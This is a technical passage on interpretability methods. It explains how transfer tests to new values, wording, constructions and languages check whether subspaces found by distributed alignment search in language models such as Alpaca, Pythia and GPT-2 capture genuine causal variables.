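Success on new test pairs of the same kind shows that the search for a subspace didn't just memorise examples, but the subspace may still rely on a pattern that the training and test pairs share. For example, if every price question asks for "Yes" or "No", a subspace that only pushes the model towards one of those words could work as well on new prices as on old ones. It would fail only when the question asked for "True" or "False".

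A transfer test changes the inputs in kind. The investigator freezes the learned subspace and measures the effect of swapping it on the changed inputs. The change may involve:

- new values, such as names that never appeared in training, in familiar sentences;
- new wording, including irrelevant text before the question or different answer words;
- new constructions or languages in which the same grammatical variable should matter;
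- new tasks that need the same intermediate step.

*RAVEL*, for example, has separate test sets for new entities and new prompt templates.

### Why transfer might reveal a genuine variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs because an investigator sees only a small sample of what a network does. The task also often has no sharp boundary. For example, a benchmark for summarising text does not contain every case of summarising.

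Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, where two faces match if they have the same expression. The child might judge each pair and then compare the judgements. If so, a child who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one should also solve the task with arrows in place of the faces. If the child fails, whatever plays the role of B2 represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

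To apply the same program to arrows, a network has to represent two arrows as "same" or "different" in the code that its later layers already use for faces. A subspace that the network uses for this will hold the right value for any input the network handles this way. There is no such reason to expect a map fitted to chance patterns in the training pairs to work on new inputs. The extreme case is the lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which they describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

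The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes the stronger position that we may call an internal state a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases. They also mention suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when step-by-step methods replace memorised answers in their hidden layers. But they require transfer to new inputs for a good explanation, not for implementing a program.

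### New prices, contexts and answer words in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* tested Alpaca's variables for the price task under three changes. For the first, the experimenters learned a new alignment for the variable "above the lower bound" using a single instruction with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then kept the rotation fixed and changed the bounds to $2.51 and $5.51. For the second, they put one of 20 irrelevant passages written by GPT-4 before the question. For the third, they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

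The table's last column shows how closely the scores across layers and token positions followed those in the original experiment on the same variables.

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, original experiment | 0.85 | 0.90 | |
| Lower bound, trained on 5.49 to 8.49 dollars | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Same alignment on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
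| Both bounds, original experiment | 0.85 | 0.86 | |
| Both bounds, irrelevant text in front | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Both bounds, "True" or "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The new bounds are a good test because the old lower bound is almost the same as the new upper bound. A subspace that recorded whether the amount was above about 5.50 dollars would have matched the program during training but failed on the second instruction. For example, 4.00 dollars is below the lower bound in the first instruction and above it in the second. The high score on the second instruction is therefore good evidence that the subspace records how the amount compares with the stated bound.

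The baseline may also have risen. If the amounts were uniform between 0 and 9.99 dollars and the model made no mistakes, a part with no effect on the answer would score about 59% with the first pair of bounds and 74% with the second. A score of 95% is still far above 74%, but the two IIAs are not directly comparable.

Adding irrelevant text shifts the position of every later token, so the second test also rules out the possibility that the subspace works only at a fixed distance from the start of the prompt. In the third test, the scores dropped mainly at the last token in the top three layers. Excluding those locations raises the correlation with the original scores from 0.87 to 0.92. Probably, the original subspaces near the output held a preference for "Yes" or "No", while those in earlier layers held something that either pair of answer words could express. The drop at the last token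 helps locate where the model turns the variable into a word.

The highest IIA might come from a different layer or token in each test, so comparing only the highest scores could miss a change of location. The high correlations make a large change of location unlikely.

The chance alignment that the experimenters found in a model with random weights failed completely under the same changes, but it is a weak baseline. It also scored 0% when they moved it to a second random model. This result is less informative, because even two trained models that store the same variable need not store it along the same directions.

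### New names in indirect object identification

When Sutter and colleagues matched random language models to the program for this task, they tested on new sentences that reused names from training. In another experiment, on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they used entirely different names for training and testing.

When tested on new names, even the complex maps no longer found a working alignment in the model with random weights. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well on the same test. The paper's discussion cites the experiment as a case where the learned map fails on new names, but the detailed results show that failure only in the model with random weights.

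A plausible explanation is that a random model gives every name an arbitrary vector. With enough training, a powerful map can learn the vectors of particular names and compute the names' order from them, but this doesn't carry over to names that weren't in its training data. A trained model processes different names in similar ways, so a map can use the results of that processing.

Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which testing on new sentences alone had not done. It did not distinguish the rotation from the non-linear map, since both worked in the trained model. The experiment also covered only one program, so it doesn't show whether a powerful map that fits the wrong program would fail on new names.

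Another of their experiments suggests that it might not. In the networks they trained to follow one of two equivalent formulas, the objects were random lists of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so practically every object in the test pairs was new. The non-linear map for the wrong formula still worked on these new objects.

New values are thus a hard test when each value has its own arbitrary code, as names do in a random model, but an easy one when they fall between values used to train the map. The test of the two formulas would be harder if it used objects with numbers outside the training range.

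### From one construction or language to another

Grammar allows larger shifts between inputs, because quite different sentences can depend on the same variable. In "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw", so the sentence can end there, whereas "I know that she saw" still needs an object such as "the dog". Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Several English constructions have fillers and gaps, including questions and relative clauses.

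Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald used DAS on these constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025). According to a later study that Boguraev and Mahowald co-wrote, subspaces learned from frequent constructions transferred more to other constructions, and infrequent constructions received more transfer. We might expect this if a model learned a mechanism mainly from common sentences and reused it for rare ones.

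The later study, by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extends the question to 15 languages. It covers four language models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and three constructions, though not every language has all three:

| Construction | Beginnings of a pair of sentences | Next words |
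|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Gender agreement | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Filler and gap | I know that / what she saw | "the" / a full stop |

The experimenters learned one direction at each layer and token position from a single language, using 100 training steps of four pairs each. They then swapped activations along it on 100 new pairs in the same language and on pairs in the other languages. For example, they could learn a direction from English sentences that end in "is" or "are" and test whether swapping along it in Italian sentences shifts the prediction from "è" toward "sono". The score measures how far a swap shifts probability from the base input's word to the source input's word, so it can rise even if the top answer stays the same.

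The learned directions had more effect in other languages than in either of two controls, and the difference was statistically significant for every construction in every model. One control tested each direction on the other constructions, to rule out directions that disturb the model's predictions in general. The other kept the sentences but scored unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give". This second control is easier to pass than the similar one in *CausalGym*, which trained DAS on the unrelated words. Here the experimenters trained each direction on the real answers, so there was little reason to expect it to affect "dog" and "give".

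A third test replaced the answers with new grammatical ones, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". For number agreement, transfer between languages remained well above both controls. For fillers and gaps, it was higher than for the unrelated words, but mostly not significantly, so there is less evidence that the filler-gap directions work for new answer words. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the smaller number of languages and to how they scaled the scores.

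The experimenters also considered that, because their sentences are close translations of one another, a direction might link "man" and "men" with their Italian equivalents without representing number. The test with new verbs doesn't exclude this, because it keeps the same nouns. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that one direction had to work for many different nouns, and it is unlikely to encode a separate translation of each.

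Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The experimenters used a database of syntactic features to measure the grammatical distance between languages, and an increase of one standard deviation lowered the transfer score by 0.32 to 1.04 at every position they tested. They take this trend as further evidence against word-by-word translation. But they also found that grammatically similar languages share more tokens and more related words, so a direction tied to particular words could produce the same trend. Transfer between languages with different scripts, which also exceeded the controls, is better evidence for a grammatical variable.

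The amount of training text did not consistently explain which languages transferred best. In the one model with public training data, the best sources of transfer also tended to be the best recipients, and these were languages close to most of the others. Overall transfer had correlations with this closeness of 0.59 for grammatical number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for fillers and gaps, compared with 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20 for the number of training documents. These figures are tentative because each comparison included only 7 to 13 languages, and for gender agreement they barely distinguish the two explanations.

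Partial transfer doesn't require two languages to use the same subspace. Suppose one language stores number along a direction v and another along w, both of length 1, and that in the second language the later layers respond only to changes along w. If the base and source differ by c along w, a swap along v moves the activations by c(v·w)v. The part of this change that lies along w is

c(v·w)² = c·cos²θ,

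where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 45° the swap has half of its full effect, and at 60° a quarter. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even an angle of 60° would be far too small to be chance. It would mean that the languages use related directions but not a single shared one.

### Using a variable to predict behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The study located causal variables using only linear maps, which could help predict how models would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods might fail. For instance, a question in the price task might give the amount in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which doesn't affect how the numbers compare but might confuse a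 model.

Geiger and his co-authors say, roughly, that models answer correctly when they have matched the new input to a procedure they already have. There are two natural ways to check for such a match.

One way to predict whether the model will answer a new input correctly is to copy the variable from that input into a familiar one. For example, the familiar question might have bounds of $1.30 and $8.55 and an amount of $0.50, so its answer is "No". The new question is in lira, and its amount is above the lower bound. If copying the variable changes the familiar question's answer to "Yes", the model has made the comparison in lira and stored it in its usual form. We can then expect it to answer the lira question correctly, provided the rest of the procedure also works. If the answer stays "No", we should expect a mistake.

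The other way is to read the variable's value from the subspace and run the high-level model with that value. The model's prediction is definite if the activations lie close to those that normally stand for "true", and less certain if they lie between the usual values for "true" and "false". This method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question.

A feature that merely correlates with success can also predict behaviour, but only on inputs where the correlation holds. A variable that the network uses should predict behaviour on a wider range of inputs, because the network's answer depends on it. Correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs are therefore better evidence that the network uses a variable than correct predictions on inputs like those in the training set.

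This use of a variable also changes how we should count failures. If a swap fails only on the lira questions that the model itself gets wrong, the alignment has identified where the model's procedure fails. Counting these failures against the alignment would penalise it for describing the model accurately.

### What a failed transfer can mean

A low score on new inputs has several possible explanations, and different checks can distinguish them.

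| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace fits accidents of the training pairs | Repeat the search on a random network or with a wrong program | The scores on familiar pairs are about as high |
| The variable is real but narrow | Score the new inputs in separate groups | Swaps succeed in some groups and fail in others |
| The network stores the variable elsewhere | Search again using the new inputs | A different subspace works for the same program |
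| The network uses another method | Test other programs on the new inputs | Another program fits better |

Before any of these checks, the investigator needs to know whether the network can do the new task. Boguraev and colleagues tested this first and found that their models scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

A learned direction can capture a real variable but cover only some of its values. For example, English number agreement distinguishes only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for two things. A direction learned from English might work for Arabic singulars and plurals but not for duals. Boguraev and colleagues note that such a failure would lower the transfer score, but readers couldn't tell from the score that the dual was the cause. They could if the three forms were scored separately.

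On the lists of related words, models change their method when the list is long, relying less on position in the middle. An investigator who learned a positional subspace from short lists and saw it fail on long ones might wrongly conclude that it was spurious even on the short lists.

When a new search finds a second subspace, mixed pairs, with one input of each kind, help show whether the network has one variable or two. In hierarchical equality, we could copy B2 from an input with faces into one with arrows. If the network has a single code for sameness, this should work as well as copying between two inputs with arrows. If swaps succeed within each kind of input but fail between them, the network probably has two separate variables that the program represents as one.

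### What a successful transfer can rest on

A subspace can also keep working because the new inputs share an accidental property of the training inputs. The network that copies a number x has hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Testing it on new values of x can't show that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is misleading, because the first neuron always equals x, even though it has no effect on the output.

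Now suppose the first neuron holds x + z, where z is another property of the input that was always 0 during training. Take a base with x = 1 and z = 0, and a source with x = 3 and z = 2. Their hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 3). Swapping the misleading direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5 instead of 3. Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 3) and the correct output. As long as z stays 0, the two candidates give the same output for any new value of x, so testing more values of x won't distinguish them.

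GPT-2 provides a weaker example from a real model. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP had its partial effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. If their diagnosis is right, a misleading direction still had an effect after the inputs changed in several ways.

The best new inputs therefore break a particular suspected correlation. The new price bounds broke the correlation with a fixed threshold. But none of the three transfer tests could rule out that Alpaca stores how far the amount lies above the lower bound instead of a truth value.

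To test whether the subspace holds only a truth value or the difference between the amount and the bound, an investigator could ask Alpaca how far the amount exceeds the bound, provided that it can answer such questions. The difference might be 2.20 dollars in the base input and 1.00 in the source input. If the subspace holds only a truth value, copying it from the source to the base should leave the answer at 2.20, since both amounts are above their bounds. If it holds the difference, and the model uses that same number to answer the new question, the answer should change to 1.00.

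An investigator has to think of a rival explanation before designing a test to rule it out, so successful transfers can't exclude every correlate. The results also depend on which inputs the investigator counts as part of the task. After each failure, the investigator can narrow the description of the variable, from sameness in general to sameness of shapes, and then to sameness of the shapes in the training set. New inputs can't refute the last description, because it predicts nothing about them. Transfer is a real test only if the investigator states, before running the swaps, which inputs the variable should cover.
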